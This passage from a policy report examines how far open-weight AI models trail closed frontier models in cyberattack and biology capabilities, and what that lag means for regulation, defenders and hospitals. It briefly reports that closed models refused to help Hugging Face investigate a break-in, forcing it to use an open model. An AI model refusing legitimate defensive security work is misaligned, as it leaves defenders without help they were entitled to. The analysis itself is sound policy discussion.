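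For a government, overestimating the lag is the worse error, because it would believe a danger was under control when anyone could download the model that posed it. Underestimating the lag is also harmful, because the government might drop a rule that would have given hospitals and utilities several more months to prepare.

*Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) describes a dispute between Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants more caution. Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Commey's analysis gives a reason to discount both arguments, because a company can profit from restrictions that don't improve security, or from openness while other people bear the harms.

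### Openness as a defence

Supporters of open weights say that restriction can hurt defenders more than attackers. In Commey's baseline, determined attackers need 12.6 months on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, while ordinary defenders need 17.1 because they can't steal weights or buy access through intermediaries. After a year of restriction, 61% of those attackers would have a substitute, but only 50% of the defenders would. Publishing the weights at that point would help a larger share of defenders than of determined attackers. It would also give the model to casual attackers who had no other way to get one, and the harm they cause could easily outweigh the benefit.

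The main real example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after closed models refused to help. Hugging Face ran the model on its own computers, so it could analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions without sending stolen credentials or attack code to an outside provider. A model several months behind the frontier was good enough for this work. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on closed services, with an already vetted open-weight model as a fallback.

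Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system which stops one attack can help stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't adapt that fast. Papadatos is right about hospitals, though Hugging Face's example shows that a skilled security team can move quickly. Openness therefore probably helps well-staffed defenders first. A shorter lag would give them better tools, but it wouldn't help hospitals adapt faster.

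One political argument for open models hardly depends on the lag. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. A user who worries that a few companies will control AI has reason to want open-weight models whether they are three months behind or twelve, as long as they are good enough to use.

### A separate lag for each danger

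None of these arguments can safely rely on a general lag. The general lag CAISI found for GLM-5.2 was two months longer than the security lag. Targeted training like GLM-5.3's can sharply raise one dangerous skill while the general lag barely changes, and filtering like Moonshot's can lower such a skill.

Biology needs its own measure for the same reason, but there is much less evidence. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks as well as security tasks. OpenAI's 2025 comparison used scores from a single date, so it doesn't measure the lag in months, and it is now several model generations old. AISI warns that its security results don't carry over to other capabilities.

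A lead of the same length also gives less protection in biology. A software company can write a patch in two weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Protecting people from a new pathogen may take a vaccine, factories to make it and clinics to give it, so a seven-month lead that is just long enough to secure a browser could be far too short.
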